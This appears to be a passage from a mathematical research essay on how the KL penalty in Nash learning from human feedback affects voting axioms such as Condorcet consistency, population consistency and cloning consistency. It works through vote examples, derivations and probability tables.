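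The distinction matters for two recent works. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026), a survey, treats a policy as aligned if no competing policy beats it, and uses the unpenalized payoff to show that the equilibrium policy has a win rate of at least one half against any opponent. If there is a Condorcet winner c, the penalized equilibrium lacks that guarantee, because "always c" beats it by at least m times the probability it gives to responses other than c. Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning*, use the same kind of game to compare AI agents, and call every agent with positive equilibrium probability a winner. They also regularize their game, but they suggest a penalty based on squared probabilities, which can give some agents zero probability. Under a KL penalty, their definition would make every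 agent a winner.

An axiom that fails at every τ is little help in judging whether a given τ is acceptable. It helps to use weaker requirements, namely that the Condorcet winner gains probability, that it gains the most, and that a Condorcet loser doesn't gain any.

### The winner always gains

A Condorcet winner c beats every other response, and every other response has positive probability under π. Its expected margin against π is therefore positive, and by the lift identity

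log lift(c) = KL(π‖μ) + (a positive number)/2τ > 0.

So a Condorcet winner always ends up above its reference probability, whatever the penalty and the reference policy.

To find out how far above, compare c with all its rivals together. Let ρ be the policy π restricted to the rivals and rescaled to add up to one, and let ν be μ treated in the same way. Average the lift identity over responses drawn from ρ. The left side becomes

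log[(1 − π(c))/(1 − μ(c))] + KL(ρ‖ν).

On the right, the rivals' margins against one another cancel, and only their losses to c remain. These come to −π(c) M(c,ρ)/2τ, where M(c,ρ) is c's average margin over the rivals. In the identity for c itself, the corresponding term is (1 − π(c)) M(c,ρ)/2τ. Subtracting the averaged identity from the identity for c gives

log odds of c under π = log odds of c under μ + M(c,ρ)/2τ + KL(ρ‖ν),

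where the odds of c are its probability divided by the probability of everything else. Nothing in the derivation requires c to be a winner, so the formula holds for any response.

For a Condorcet winner the average margin is at least m and the divergence is at least zero. The penalty therefore leaves the winner with odds of at least exp(m/2τ) times its reference odds, and

1 − π(c) ≤ [(1 − μ(c))/μ(c)] exp(−m/2τ).

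The probability of everything else shrinks exponentially as 1/τ grows, at a rate set by the winner's narrowest win. The bound is exact when the rivals tie with one another and all lose to c by the same margin, so nothing better is possible from m and μ(c) alone. It gives the largest τ that guarantees the winner a probability of 99%:

| narrowest win | winner starts at 50% | starts at 1% | starts at one in a million |
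|---|---|---|---|
| 51–49 | 0.0022 | 0.0011 | 0.0005 |
| 55–45 | 0.011 | 0.0054 | 0.0027 |
| 60–40 | 0.022 | 0.011 | 0.0054 |
| 75–25 | 0.054 | 0.027 | 0.014 |

The permitted τ depends much more on the winner's margin than on its starting probability. Halving the margin halves the permitted τ, while the starting probability would have to fall from 1% to one in a million to have the same effect. At τ = 0.008, a winner that starts at 1% is guaranteed to reach 99% only if it beats every rival by at least 57.4 to 42.6.

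### The winner can trail a compromise

A Condorcet winner does not always gain more than every other response. Suppose 100 people vote on three responses, c, d and e. Fifty rank them c, d, e, five rank them c, e, d, and forty-five rank them d, e, c. Then c beats both d and e by 55 to 45, and d beats e by 95 to 5. The reference policy gives each response a probability of one third.

Against the equilibrium π, the expected margin of c is 0.1(π(d) + π(e)), and that of d is 0.9π(e) − 0.1π(c). Since the three probabilities add up to one, the difference is

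0.1 − 0.9π(e).

So c has the higher lift only if e has probability below 1/9. When e has probability 1/9, c and d tie at 4/9 each. The expected margin of c is then 0.056, which is 0.5 higher than e's margin of −0.444. Because c is four times as likely as e, the fixed-point equation requires log 4 = 0.5/(2τ), which gives τ = 1/(4 log 4) ≈ 0.180. No other τ produces a tie, and the equilibrium changes continuously with τ, so c is more likely than d when τ is below this value and less likely when τ is above it.

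| τ | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.347 | 0.374 | 0.279 |
| 0.180 | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.111 |
| 0.05 | 0.687 | 0.296 | 0.018 |
| 0.01 | 0.987 | 0.008 | 0.005 |

The problem comes from e, which nobody ranks first. A strong penalty keeps e common, and d does far better than c against it. This reflects the Borda limit, since d wins an average of 70% of comparisons against the other two responses and c wins only 55%. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda rule as favouring broad acceptability over pairwise dominance, which fits the votes here, as only five people rank d last while forty-five rank c last. Someone who likes compromises might prefer the equilibrium at τ = 1, though Halpern and colleagues also report the standard complaint that the Borda rule rewards bland options over distinctive ones.

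The winner stays ahead of any rival once the other responses are rare enough, because its expected margin exceeds the rival's by at least m minus the combined probability of those other responses. Here m is 0.1, so c must lead d whenever e has probability below 0.1, which is close to the exact threshold of 1/9. At τ = 0.008 the winner reaches 99.6%, so a developer who uses a penalty that weak would not see this failure with a three-way vote and an even reference policy. The failure becomes a concern when the winner's margins are small, when μ gives the winner little probability, or when the developer raises τ.

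### A Condorcet loser can gain

One would hope that a response that loses to every other response by majority at least loses probability. It can gain instead. Take 100 voters and three responses, c, d and l. Forty-six people rank them c, d, l, five rank them d, c, l, and forty-nine rank them l, c, d. Both c and d beat l by 51 to 49, so l is a Condorcet loser, and c beats d by 95 to 5. Starting again from one third each:

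| τ | c | d | l |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.383 | 0.284 | 0.334 |
| 0.2 | 0.510 | 0.123 | 0.368 |
| 0.05 | 0.556 | 0.004 | 0.441 |
| 0.01 | 0.731 | under 0.001 | 0.269 |

At τ = 0.2, the loser's probability rises from its reference value of 0.333 to about 0.37. It exceeds that value for every τ between about 0.014 and 1.1, and peaks at 0.44 near τ = 0.05.

The odds of l rise because the divergence term in the formula outweighs the margin term. The margin term is −0.02/(2τ), or −0.05 at τ = 0.2. The divergence term is 0.20, because c and d now split their part of the probability 81 to 19 instead of evenly. The log odds of l therefore rise by 0.15. Because d loses badly to c, it loses most of its probability, and some of that goes to l, which loses only narrowly.

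A Condorcet loser has a negative expected margin against π. Because the average margin of π against itself is zero, at least one response must have a positive expected margin, and therefore a higher lift than the loser. A Condorcet winner, if one exists, also has a higher lift than the loser. If the reference policy is uniform, the loser is therefore never the most likely response, and any Condorcet winner is more likely than the loser.

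The Smith set as a whole is less protected than a single Condorcet winner. Suppose 300 people vote on red, blue, green and brown. A hundred share Ana's ranking of the first three colours, a hundred share Bob's and a hundred share Carla's, which produces the familiar cycle with margins of 1/3. In each hundred, 51 people put brown last and 49 put it first, so brown loses to every other colour by 51% to 49%, and the Smith set is red, blue and green. Suppose also that the reference policy answers red 88% of the time, brown 10%, and blue and green 1% each.

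| τ | red | blue | green | brown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reference policy | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| 0.008 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.17 |

Even at τ = 0.008 the Smith set falls from 90% to 83%, and brown, which loses to everything, gains. Applying the same derivation to a group of responses that all beat brown by a margin m shows that their combined odds change by a factor of

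exp(m/2τ − D),

where D is the divergence of the group's internal split from the split under μ. Here m/2τ is 1.25 and D is 1.89, mostly because the votes move so much probability from red to green and blue. A single Condorcet winner has no internal split, so D is zero and its odds can only rise. For a larger Smith set D can be positive, but it stays bounded as τ falls, while m/2τ grows without limit. In this example the Smith set starts to gain once τ drops below about 0.005, and in the limit it takes everything.

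The failure occurs only if a response loses narrowly to every other response and the reference policy is far from the split that the votes imply within the Smith set. A lopsided reference policy is plausible, since a model may already answer a prompt the same way most of the time. Margins as small as 51–49 may be less common. If brown lost to each colour by 55 to 45 instead, m/2τ would be 6.25 at τ = 0.008, and brown would have almost no probability.

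### How much a narrow majority should win

People disagree about whether it is bad for a Condorcet winner to get probability less than 1. Maura-Rivero and colleagues think a model should return the Condorcet winner whenever there is one, because it best represents the group. They also object to the KL penalty, which in their view leaves a model trained with RLHF somewhere between a model that always gives the response with the highest win rate in the preference data, which need not be the majority's choice, and a pretrained model that merely predicts text and has no guarantee of alignment. A similar objection applies to Nash learning, because the penalty moves its equilibrium away from the maximal lottery and toward the reference policy.

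The case against always returning the Condorcet winner is strongest when the vote is close. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) consider two responses, one of which barely more than half the population prefers. Without a penalty, both RLHF and Nash learning always return the more popular response. The model then never returns the one that nearly half the population prefers, and it switches completely to that response if a few people change their minds. Kim and colleagues propose an axiom, *population-proportional alignment*, which requires the probability of each response to be at least some positive fraction of the share of people who rank it first. The fraction may depend on the votes. They prove that no rule can satisfy both this axiom and Condorcet consistency.

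Shi and colleagues share the concern about disregarding 49% of the annotators. They study *preference matching*, which requires the model to reproduce a target policy that reflects the range of opinion. In a two-way vote that follows the Bradley–Terry model, the target is the vote shares. They prove that, in general, no smooth function of P gives a game whose only equilibrium is the target, and suggest regularization may be needed to reach it.

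The KL penalty can bring probabilities close to the vote shares, but only in a special case. With two responses, an even reference policy and τ = 1/4, a response preferred by a 60–40 majority gets a probability of 59.9%, and one preferred 80–20 gets 76.9%. A unanimous favourite gets only 88.1%, however, and this τ is about thirty times the value Munos and colleagues chose. More importantly, the match disappears when the reference policy is uneven. If μ gives the majority's favourite 10%, a 51–49 vote at τ = 1/4 raises it to only 10.4%.

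A weaker penalty doesn't remove the dependence on μ. For the same 51–49 vote at τ = 0.008:

| reference probability of the minority's favourite | equilibrium probability |
|---|---|
| 10% | 3% |
| 50% | 22% |
| 90% | 72% |

The same 49% of voters get 3% or 72% of the responses, depending on the model's response probabilities before the vote. This seems to me the penalty's main defect as a way of protecting minorities. The penalty satisfies the weakest form of Kim and colleagues' axiom, as does any rule that gives every response positive probability. But it also protects responses without supporters. In the vote over c, d and e, e gets 28% at τ = 1 even though nobody ranks it first.

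Kim and colleagues offer a rule that makes the same trade-off using only the votes and a parameter β, which the developer chooses. Each response's score u is the smallest share of people who prefer it to any one rival, and its probability is proportional to u exp(βu). At β = 0 the probabilities are proportional to the scores, and as β grows the rule approaches one that always picks a Condorcet winner. The scores of c, d and e are 0.55, 0.45 and 0.05, so at β = 0 their probabilities are 52%, 43% and 5%, fairly close to their first-place shares of 55%, 45% and 0%. Kim and colleagues tested the rule on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. As β increased, the win rate against a randomly chosen film rose from 60% to 78%, while the smallest ratio of a film's probability to its first-place share fell from 0.49 to zero.

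The penalty softens the abrupt switch that Kim and colleagues object to. With two responses and an even reference policy, a change from 49–51 to 51–49 moves the first response's probability from 22% to 78% at τ = 0.008, instead of from 0% to 100%. The preference model therefore does less damage when it puts a narrow majority on the wrong side. However, the exact percentages now matter. If the preference model reports a 51–49 majority as 55–45, the unpenalized equilibrium stays the same, but the penalized equilibrium at τ = 0.008 multiplies the favourite's odds under the reference policy by 518 instead of 3.5.

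## Merging two groups of voters

Population consistency fares better under the penalty than the Condorcet axioms do. The axiom requires that if two groups of voters would each choose the same lottery, it must also be a possible choice for the two groups combined. The penalized equilibrium satisfies this exactly, for every penalty strength τ and reference policy μ. Brandl and colleagues motivate the axiom as a safeguard against a planner manipulating the result by splitting the electorate. A developer who collects preferences in several countries has a similar reason to want it, because if the annotators in each country lead to the same policy, pooling their answers shouldn't lead to a different one.

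### Why the axiom survives

*A Robust Characterization of Nash Equilibrium* (Brandl and Brandt, 2023) applies the same axiom to games in general and explains it with a coin toss that decides which of two games the players will play. The players must choose their strategies before the toss. If the same strategies are an equilibrium in both games, they should also be an equilibrium of the game that includes the toss. In a preference game, the toss decides which group of voters judges the responses.

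Let the two groups have margin matrices M₁ and M₂, and let the first group make up a share λ of the combined electorate. The margin matrix of the union is then M = λM₁ + (1 − λ)M₂. If π is the equilibrium for both groups, the fixed-point equation gives

log(π(y)/μ(y)) = (M₁π)(y)/2τ + a constant,

log(π(y)/μ(y)) = (M₂π)(y)/2τ + a constant.

If we multiply the first line by λ and the second by 1 − λ, then add them, the left side stays the same and the right side becomes (Mπ)(y)/2τ plus a constant. So π solves the equation for the union, and because the solution is unique, π is the union's equilibrium.

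Because the penalized game has only one equilibrium, it also satisfies a stronger axiom, *reinforcement*. This axiom requires that when two groups have some choices in common, their union chooses exactly those. Maximal lotteries fail reinforcement when the union is tied, as with the two trios whose rankings are exact opposites. The advantage over maximal lotteries is small, though, because Brandl and colleagues show that electorates with several maximal lotteries are negligibly rare.

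The proof doesn't depend on the KL divergence. Replace τ KL(π‖μ) with any fixed convex function Ω(π). A policy π is an equilibrium if no other policy gets more than one half against it, which means that

expected margin of π′ over π ≤ 2[Ω(π′) − Ω(π)] for every policy π′.

The votes appear only on the left side of the inequality, which is linear in them, so if the inequality holds for M₁ and for M₂, it holds for any weighted average of the two. Setting Ω to zero gives the proof for maximal lotteries. If Ω is strictly convex, the equilibrium is unique, so reinforcement holds as well.

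This generality is useful because researchers also study other penalties. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, point out that the fastest known learning guarantees are mostly specific to KL. Ma and colleagues credit Korkmaz with proving population consistency and several other axioms for the KL penalty. They warn that such results do not generally carry over to other strongly convex penalties, but population consistency does.

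### What the proof needs

The proof assumes that both groups and their union share a reference policy. Suppose two equally large groups choose between blue and red at τ = 0.1. The first group prefers blue by 60–40 and has a reference policy that gives blue 50%, so its equilibrium gives blue 73%. The second group is evenly split and has a reference policy that gives blue 73%, so its equilibrium also gives blue 73%. The union prefers blue by 55–45, and its equilibrium gives blue 62% with the first reference policy and 82% with the second. To get 73%, the developer would have to average the two reference policies in log-odds.

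The penalty strength τ must also be the same for both groups and their union. With an even reference policy, a group split 60–40 for blue at τ = 0.1 and a group split 80–20 at τ = 0.3 both give blue 73%. Their union, split 70–30, gives blue 88% at τ = 0.1 and 66% at τ = 0.3. It gives blue 73% only at τ = 0.2, the average of the two strengths.

Margins must be shares of the electorate, not vote counts. Suppose a developer uses counts and sets the penalty so that ten voters who split 6–4 give blue 73%. A second group of ten with the same votes also gives blue 73%. Together they split 12–8, so the margin doubles from 2 votes to 4, the shift in log-odds doubles from 1 to 2, and blue gets 88%, just as if the penalty had been halved. This violates *homogeneity*, the condition that replicating the whole electorate changes nothing. It also violates population consistency, which, as Brandl and Brandt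 note in their 2026 paper, implies that a lottery chosen by one electorate remains a possible choice for several copies of it. Maximal lotteries are the same with counts as with shares, because doubling every margin doesn't change which expected margins are negative.

A developer who uses counts has to give up population consistency, but could defend the choice by arguing that more votes are better evidence, so the model should move further from μ as they come in. This treats μ as a kind of prior belief, which enough data should override.

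The last condition is that each group must keep the same weight across all pairwise comparisons when the developer pools the data, with or without a penalty. Suppose one group has the colour cycle of Ana, Bob and Carla, the other has the reverse cycle, and the reference policy is even. Both groups then give each colour one third at every τ. If all the red–blue comparisons come from the first group and all the others from the second, red beats both other colours by 1/3 in the pooled data. Red then gets 73% at τ = 0.1 and 100% without a penalty. This condition may be the hardest to meet, because real preference data often come from annotators who each see only some of the comparisons.

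### How often two groups agree

Population consistency applies only when both groups choose exactly the same lottery. Take two groups of equal size that prefer blue to red by 60–40 and 80–20. Both have "always blue" as their maximal lottery, so the axiom requires their union to allow it. With the penalty at τ = 0.1 and an even reference policy, they no longer agree:

| | vote | blue, no penalty | blue, τ = 0.1 | log-odds of blue |
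|---|---|---|---|---|
| first group | 60–40 | 100% | 73% | 1 |
| second group | 80–20 | 100% | 95% | 3 |
| union | 70–30 | 100% | 88% | 2 |

The union's log-odds are the average of the two groups' log-odds. This is a sensible compromise, but it follows from the two-response formula, not from the axiom, which doesn't cover groups that disagree.

Brandl and colleagues observe that with two options, population consistency requires only that an option's probability never fall as its vote share rises. Majority rule and a lottery proportional to the votes both satisfy this. With two options and a KL penalty, the probability rises strictly with the vote share, so two groups choose the same lottery only if their vote shares are the same, and the axiom then requires only homogeneity.

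With three responses, two groups can choose the same lottery even when their votes differ. In the previous section's vote over c, d and e, c beat both rivals by 55–45 and d beat e by 95–5. At τ ≈ 0.180 with a uniform reference policy, c and d each got probability 4/9 and e got 1/9. A second group, in which c and d tie and both beat e by 75–25, chooses the same lottery at that τ. The axiom therefore requires the combined group to choose it too, and it does. The two groups no longer agree at τ = 0.05, where the first gives c 69% and the second gives it 50%.

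The difference comes from the shape of the set of margin matrices that select a given lottery. Without a penalty, "always blue" is a maximal lottery whenever none of blue's margins is negative. The matrices that meet this condition form a *cone*, meaning that any positive multiple of a matrix in the set is also in the set. The cone has the same dimension as the space of margin matrices. If separate coin tosses decided each pairwise majority among three responses in two electorates, both electorates would have the same Condorcet winner with probability 3/16.

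With the KL penalty, the lift identity fixes the expected margin of every response against π. For n responses this gives n equations, one of which is redundant because π always ties with itself. The other n − 1 equations each remove one dimension, so the margins with equilibrium π form a lower-dimensional slice. This slice is not a cone unless π = μ, because doubling the margins generally changes the equilibrium.

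| responses | dimensions of the space of margin matrices | dimensions selecting "always blue", no penalty | dimensions selecting a given lottery, KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| 10 | 45 | 45 | 36 |

Two electorates drawn at random from a continuous distribution would therefore almost never have the same penalized equilibrium. Sharing a lottery can also be rare without the penalty. A maximal lottery that gives k responses positive probability must tie with each of them, which imposes k − 1 equations. If it mixes all n responses, that makes n − 1 equations, as many as under the penalty. The main effect of the penalty is that the axiom almost never applies to electorates with the same Condorcet winner, the case where it applied most widely before.

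A squared penalty would preserve more of those cases. Under the one Ma and colleagues use, with a weight of 0.01, a response that beats every rival by at least 50.5–49.5 still gets probability one, so groups can agree exactly. They applied it to votes from LMArena, where people compare answers from two anonymous chatbots, and measured the total variation distance between subgroups' equilibria. This is the largest difference between the probabilities two lotteries give to any set of options. The distance averaged 0.61 across five language groups and was 0.90 between coding and other prompts, but it was zero between prompts labelled as testing instruction-following and the rest. Under a KL penalty, the last two subgroups would almost certainly have differed at least slightly.

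### When two groups nearly agree

Exact agreement is rare, and near-agreement does not always carry over to the union. With two responses, the union's probabilities always lie between those of the two groups, but with three they can fall outside that range. Suppose 50% of the first group rank the responses blue, red, green; 10% rank them blue, green, red; and 40% rank them red, green, blue. The second group has the same rankings with red and green swapped. Blue beats both rivals by 60–40 in each group. At τ = 0.1 with an even reference policy, blue gets 63% in each group but only 58% in the union of the two groups if they are equal in size. This happens because each group makes one of blue's rivals rare, while in the union the two rivals tie and together keep more probability.

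The colour cycle gives a more extreme example. Let μ give red 80% and blue and green 10% each, and let the second group have the reverse cycle. At τ = 0.008:

| | red | blue | green |
|---|---|---|---|
| first group | 34% | 30% | 36% |
| second group | 34% | 36% | 30% |
| union | 80% | 10% | 10% |

The groups' opposite votes cancel out, so the union returns to the reference policy. As τ goes to zero, both groups approach one third for each colour, but the union stays at μ. *So the rule that the vanishing penalty selects, the maximal lottery closest to μ, violates population consistency, even though the penalized equilibrium satisfies it at every positive τ.*

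The penalty does limit how far the union can move. Let π₁ be the first group's equilibrium and π the union's. Subtract their fixed-point equations, multiply by π(y) − π₁(y) and sum over responses, as in the uniqueness proof. This gives

KL(π‖π₁) + KL(π₁‖π) = (1 − λ)/2τ × Σ (π(y) − π₁(y)) ((M₂ − M₁)π₁)(y).

The difference between the largest and smallest values of ((M₂ − M₁)π₁)(y), written s, measures how differently the two groups judge the responses against π₁. Pinsker's inequality, a standard lower bound on the KL divergence, implies that the total variation distance between π and π₁ is at most (1 − λ)s/(8τ). In the cycle above, s is 0.07, but the bound allows a distance of 0.54, and the actual distance is 0.46. For two groups of equal size at τ = 0.008, the bound guarantees a distance of at most 0.1 only if s is below 0.013. At τ = 0.1, s can be as large as 0.16.

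Ma and colleagues prove a similar bound for penalties with finite slopes. They also show that the unpenalized game has no such bound, because an arbitrarily small change in a near-tied vote can switch the maximal lottery from one response to another. Near-agreement is therefore more reliable under a strong penalty than under maximal lotteries.

### What is left of the axiom

Population consistency arguably remains a meaningful requirement under the KL penalty, partly because it still rules out some methods. One such method is cubing the margins before solving the game. Without the KL penalty, this breaks the axiom only if there are at least four options, according to Brandl and colleagues. With the penalty, three are enough, because whether two groups agree now depends on the exact margins. The axiom also survives for the same reason that it holds for maximal lotteries, which is that votes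 enter the equilibrium conditions linearly.

The opposing argument is that population consistency is valuable mainly in combination with majority rule. Population consistency alone is easy to satisfy. Borda's rule satisfies it, and so does a rule that allows every lottery regardless of the votes. But Young and Levenglick proved in 1978 that no rule that returns sets of winners, rather than lotteries, can satisfy both population consistency and Condorcet consistency. Brandl and Brandt report that with three options, the conflict already appears in electorates of at most nine voters. Maximal lotteries avoid the conflict by randomizing, whereas the penalized equilibrium gives up exact Condorcet consistency.

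For two groups with the same Condorcet winner, the bound from the previous section is more useful than the axiom. A response that beats every rival by at least a given margin in both groups also does so in their union, so the bound applies there too. For a winner that starts at 1%, margins of 57.4–42.6 in both groups guarantee 99% in the union at τ = 0.008 but only 2% at τ = 0.1. The axiom holds at every τ, but a shared Condorcet winner is guaranteed a high probability in the union only when the penalty is weak compared with the margins.

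By the characterization theorem, population consistency and composition consistency together define maximal lotteries. The penalized equilibrium is population-consistent but is not the maximal lottery, so it must violate composition consistency.

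## Duplicate and near-duplicate responses

Composition consistency fails for every reference policy that does not depend on the votes. The argument from the characterization theorem still holds if the developer chooses a separate reference policy for each possible list of responses.

The theorem doesn't settle whether the weaker axiom, cloning consistency, survives the KL penalty. Brandl and colleagues note that random dictatorship satisfies both cloning consistency and population consistency, so maximal lotteries are not the only rule that does. Under the penalty, the answer depends on how the reference policy changes when a response is duplicated.

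Duplicates are a bigger problem for language models than for elections. Halpern and colleagues point out that a model's probability often concentrates on a few answers and styles, so the same answer appears in many versions that differ in wording, order or length. The number of versions in the dataset depends on how developers sampled and filtered the responses, as well as on what people prefer. If a method's result depends on the number of versions, arbitrary choices in data collection can change it.

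### Two ways to add a duplicate

Suppose again that 60% of people prefer blue to red, τ = 0.1 and the reference policy gives each colour one half, so the model says blue with probability 73%. Now suppose the model can say red in two ways, "Red" and "My favourite is red", and people are evenly split between them. Blue's new probability depends on where the second wording gets its reference probability.

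If the reference policy is a fixed distribution over texts, the two wordings split red's reference probability of one half, and blue stays at 73%. The same holds in general. Let B be a component whose members all tie with one another, and let μ(B) be their total reference probability. Members of B have the same margin against every response outside B and a margin of zero against each other, so they have the same expected margin against any policy. Take the equilibrium in which a single response with reference probability μ(B) replaces B, and divide that response's probability among the members in proportion to μ. No expected margin changes, so the new policy solves the fixed-point equation for the longer list. The solution is unique, so this policy is the equilibrium, and tied clones leave every probability outside B unchanged at any τ.

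The reference policy may instead change when the list grows. This happens if the developer penalizes distance from the uniform distribution, which amounts to rewarding *entropy*, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its probability. With two wordings of red, the reference probability of blue falls from one half to one third. The votes still multiply the odds of blue by 2.72, but the odds now start at 1:2, so blue gets 58%. With three wordings, blue gets 48% and loses its lead, although a clear majority prefers it, because red can be worded in more ways.

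| wordings of red | blue at τ = 0.1 | blue at τ = 0.02 | blue at τ = 0.008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 2 | 58% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 3 | 48% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 21% | 94% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 13% | 99.6% |
| 1,000,000 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 21% |

A text with twenty places where either of two words would do has 1,048,576 versions, so a million wordings is realistic. Blue has many wordings too, and only the ratio between the two counts matters. But a long answer has far more versions than a short one, so a uniform reference policy favours the longer answer.

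A weak penalty delays this effect but doesn't always remove it. If blue and red tie, the equilibrium equals the reference policy at every τ, so adding a second wording of red under a uniform reference policy lowers blue's probability from one half to one third.

Nash learning as Munos and colleagues describe it fits the first reading, because the reference policy is a trained language model that already assigns a probability to every text. Duplicates can still affect the result through the reference model's training data. If a developer fine-tunes the model on a dataset with three paraphrases of the same answer, the model will probably give that answer a higher total probability, and the penalty will then keep the equilibrium close to that higher value. The first reading guarantees only that the number of wordings doesn't matter when the answer's total probability under μ is fixed.

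### The red bus and the blue bus

Economists know the second reading's problem from the logit model of individual choice, which uses the same exponential formula as the logit equilibrium. *A maximum entropy model of bounded rational decision-making with prior beliefs* (2021) gives Gérard Debreu's classic example from 1960. A traveller is indifferent between a car and a blue bus, and takes each half the time. A bus company then adds a red bus that differs only in colour. Intuitively, the traveller should still drive half the time and split the other half between the buses. In the logit model, however, the ratio between the probabilities of two options never depends on the other options. The car and the blue bus therefore remain equally likely, and the two buses are as likely as each other, so each of the three gets one third.

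According to *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025), the logit model is the only random utility model with this property. Random utility models assume that people pick the option with the highest value after random variation is added. *RLHF and IIA* (2023) gives a language version of the example. If half of people prefer dogs and half prefer cats, adding "feline" next to "cat" lowers the logit probability of "dog", even though nobody's opinion of dogs has changed.

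With a uniform reference policy, the penalized equilibrium is a logit equilibrium, and the table above shows the bus problem with a 60–40 majority. Blue is 2.72 times as likely as any single wording of red, however many wordings there are, so each additional wording lowers blue's probability.

The traditional remedy, a nested model, resembles the first reading. *The Physics of Traffic and Regional Development* (2013) describes one in which the traveller first chooses between car and bus, and only then between buses. A reference policy that first picks a colour and then a wording has the same structure. When people are indifferent between the wordings, the equilibrium keeps this structure.

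### No fixed reference policy works for every vote

The first reading assumes that the developer knows whose probability the new response should share. But whether two responses are clones depends on the voters. Take three responses, blue, red and purple. One electorate thinks of purple as a kind of red:

- one voter ranks blue, red, purple;
- one ranks blue, purple, red;
- one ranks red, purple, blue;
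- one ranks purple, red, blue.

Purple is next to red in all four rankings, so the two are clones. Every margin is zero, so the equilibrium equals the reference policy. Without purple, blue and red also tie, and the equilibrium is the reference policy for the shorter list. Cloning consistency therefore requires blue to have the same reference probability on both lists.

A second electorate thinks of purple as a kind of blue. Its four rankings are those of the first electorate with blue and red swapped. Blue and purple are now clones, so cloning consistency requires red to have the same reference probability on both lists. Blue and red have a combined reference probability of one on the short list, so they must also have it on the long list. This leaves zero for purple, which contradicts the assumption that μ gives every response positive probability.

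So at every τ, no reference policy that the developer fixes without knowing the votes can give cloning consistency in every vote. Ties between non-clones simplify the argument but aren't necessary. The same conclusion follows if the first electorate prefers blue to red and to purple by 60–40, and the second prefers blue and purple to red by 60–40, as long as the clones tie.

The same result also follows from neutrality, the condition that renaming the options only renames the outcome. Brandl and Brandt note that cloning consistency implies neutrality. When all margins are zero, a neutral rule must give every option the same probability, so the reference policy would have to be uniform on every list. But the uniform reference policy fails cloning consistency, as the example with the wordings of red showed.

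This failure seems tolerable for a developer with a fixed reference model, because a language model's set of possible texts doesn't grow when somebody thinks of a new paraphrase. With one fixed distribution over all texts, the first electorate's equilibrium treats red and purple as a single response with their combined reference probability, and the second electorate's does the same with blue and purple. The equilibrium therefore matches each electorate's view of what counts as a duplicate, provided the duplicates tie. It fails the axiom because the axiom compares a list that includes the duplicate with a shorter list that omits it, and the two electorates need different reference policies for the shorter list.

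### What happens inside a component

People usually do have preferences between wordings, and then even the first reading breaks down. Let B be a component, let q be its total probability under the equilibrium π, and let σ be its internal split, so that π(y) = qσ(y) for each member y. All members have the same expected margin g from comparisons with outside responses. Comparisons inside the component contribute the rest:

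(Mπ)(y) = g + q (Mσ)(y).

Put this into the fixed-point equation. The factor exp(g/2τ) is the same for every member, so it disappears into the constant, and

σ(y) ∝ μ_B(y) exp(q (Mσ)(y)/2τ),

where μ_B is the reference policy's own split inside B. This is the fixed-point equation for a vote on the members of B alone, with τ/q in place of τ. *A component with total probability q divides its probability as if the penalty were 1/q times as strong.* Composition consistency would require the same split as at strength τ.

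To find the component's total, take logarithms of the fixed-point equation and average over σ. The internal margins cancel, because σ ties with itself, and this leaves

q = μ(B) exp(−D) exp(g/2τ)/Z, where D = KL(σ‖μ_B).

The component affects the responses outside it as a single response with reference probability μ(B)exp(−D) would. The factor exp(−D) is one if the votes don't change how probability is split within the component, and smaller otherwise.

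Suppose that 90% of people prefer "Red" to "My favourite is red", and that each wording has a reference probability of one quarter. Blue still has one half and beats both by 60–40. At τ = 0.1:

| | blue | "Red" | "My favourite is red" |
|---|---|---|---|
| what composition consistency requires | 73.1% | 26.4% | 0.5% |
| penalized equilibrium | 75.2% | 18.1% | 6.7% |

In a vote between only the two wordings, the better one would get 98%. In the full vote, red has only a quarter of the probability, so the penalty acts on its wordings as if τ were 0.4. The better wording then gets 73% of red's total, and the clumsy one gets 27%, about fourteen times the 2% it should get.

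Blue's gain of two percentage points violates cloning consistency, because nobody's opinion of blue has changed. The gain comes from D, which is 0.11 here. The penalty grows as the policy shifts from the clumsy wording to the better one, but the shift doesn't help against blue, since both wordings lose to blue by the same margin. An answer that the reference model words badly therefore loses probability to one that it words well. With two equally likely wordings, D can't exceed log 2, so the rival's odds can at most double, but with a hundred they could rise by up to a factor of a hundred.

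Weakening the penalty restores composition consistency for components that keep a positive probability, because τ/q then goes to zero along with τ. An earlier example added a long wording of blue to the colour cycle of Ana, Bob and Carla, and two of the three voters preferred the short one. The maximal lottery gives the short wording all of blue's third. With a reference policy that gives each colour one third and splits blue evenly, the penalized equilibrium gives:

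| τ | blue in total | short wording's share of blue | its share in a vote on the two wordings alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 51% | 54% |
| 0.1 | 33% | 63% | 84% |
| 0.02 | 33% | 94% | over 99.9% |
| 0.008 | 33% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

In a component that loses the vote, however, preference training hardly improves the wording. In the 60–40 vote at τ = 0.008, red's total probability is about four in a million. Within red's component, the penalty therefore acts as if τ were over 2,000, so the two wordings of red stay equally likely even though 90% of people prefer one of them. This does little harm because the model almost never says red, but a developer who later steers the model toward an unpopular answer will get roughly the reference model's wording.

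### Near-duplicates

Exact clones are rare once many people vote, because two options stop being clones if even one voter ranks another option between them. Delemazure (2026), in *Independence of Approximate Clones*, found no exact pair in rankings from 1,070 local elections in Scotland, where parties often run several candidates at once, but found at least one in 22 of 48 figure skating competitions with seven to nine judges each. In a third dataset, which is closer to language-model training, groups of five people ranked four statements that a language model had written to summarize the group's opinions. Delemazure notes that these statements are often very similar.

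Delemazure measures how far apart two options are by the share of voters who don't rank them next to each other. In the Scottish elections, this share averaged 24% for the closest pair in each contest, and almost all pairs with a share of 20% or less were from the same party. The closer two candidates were, the less often removing one changed the winner.

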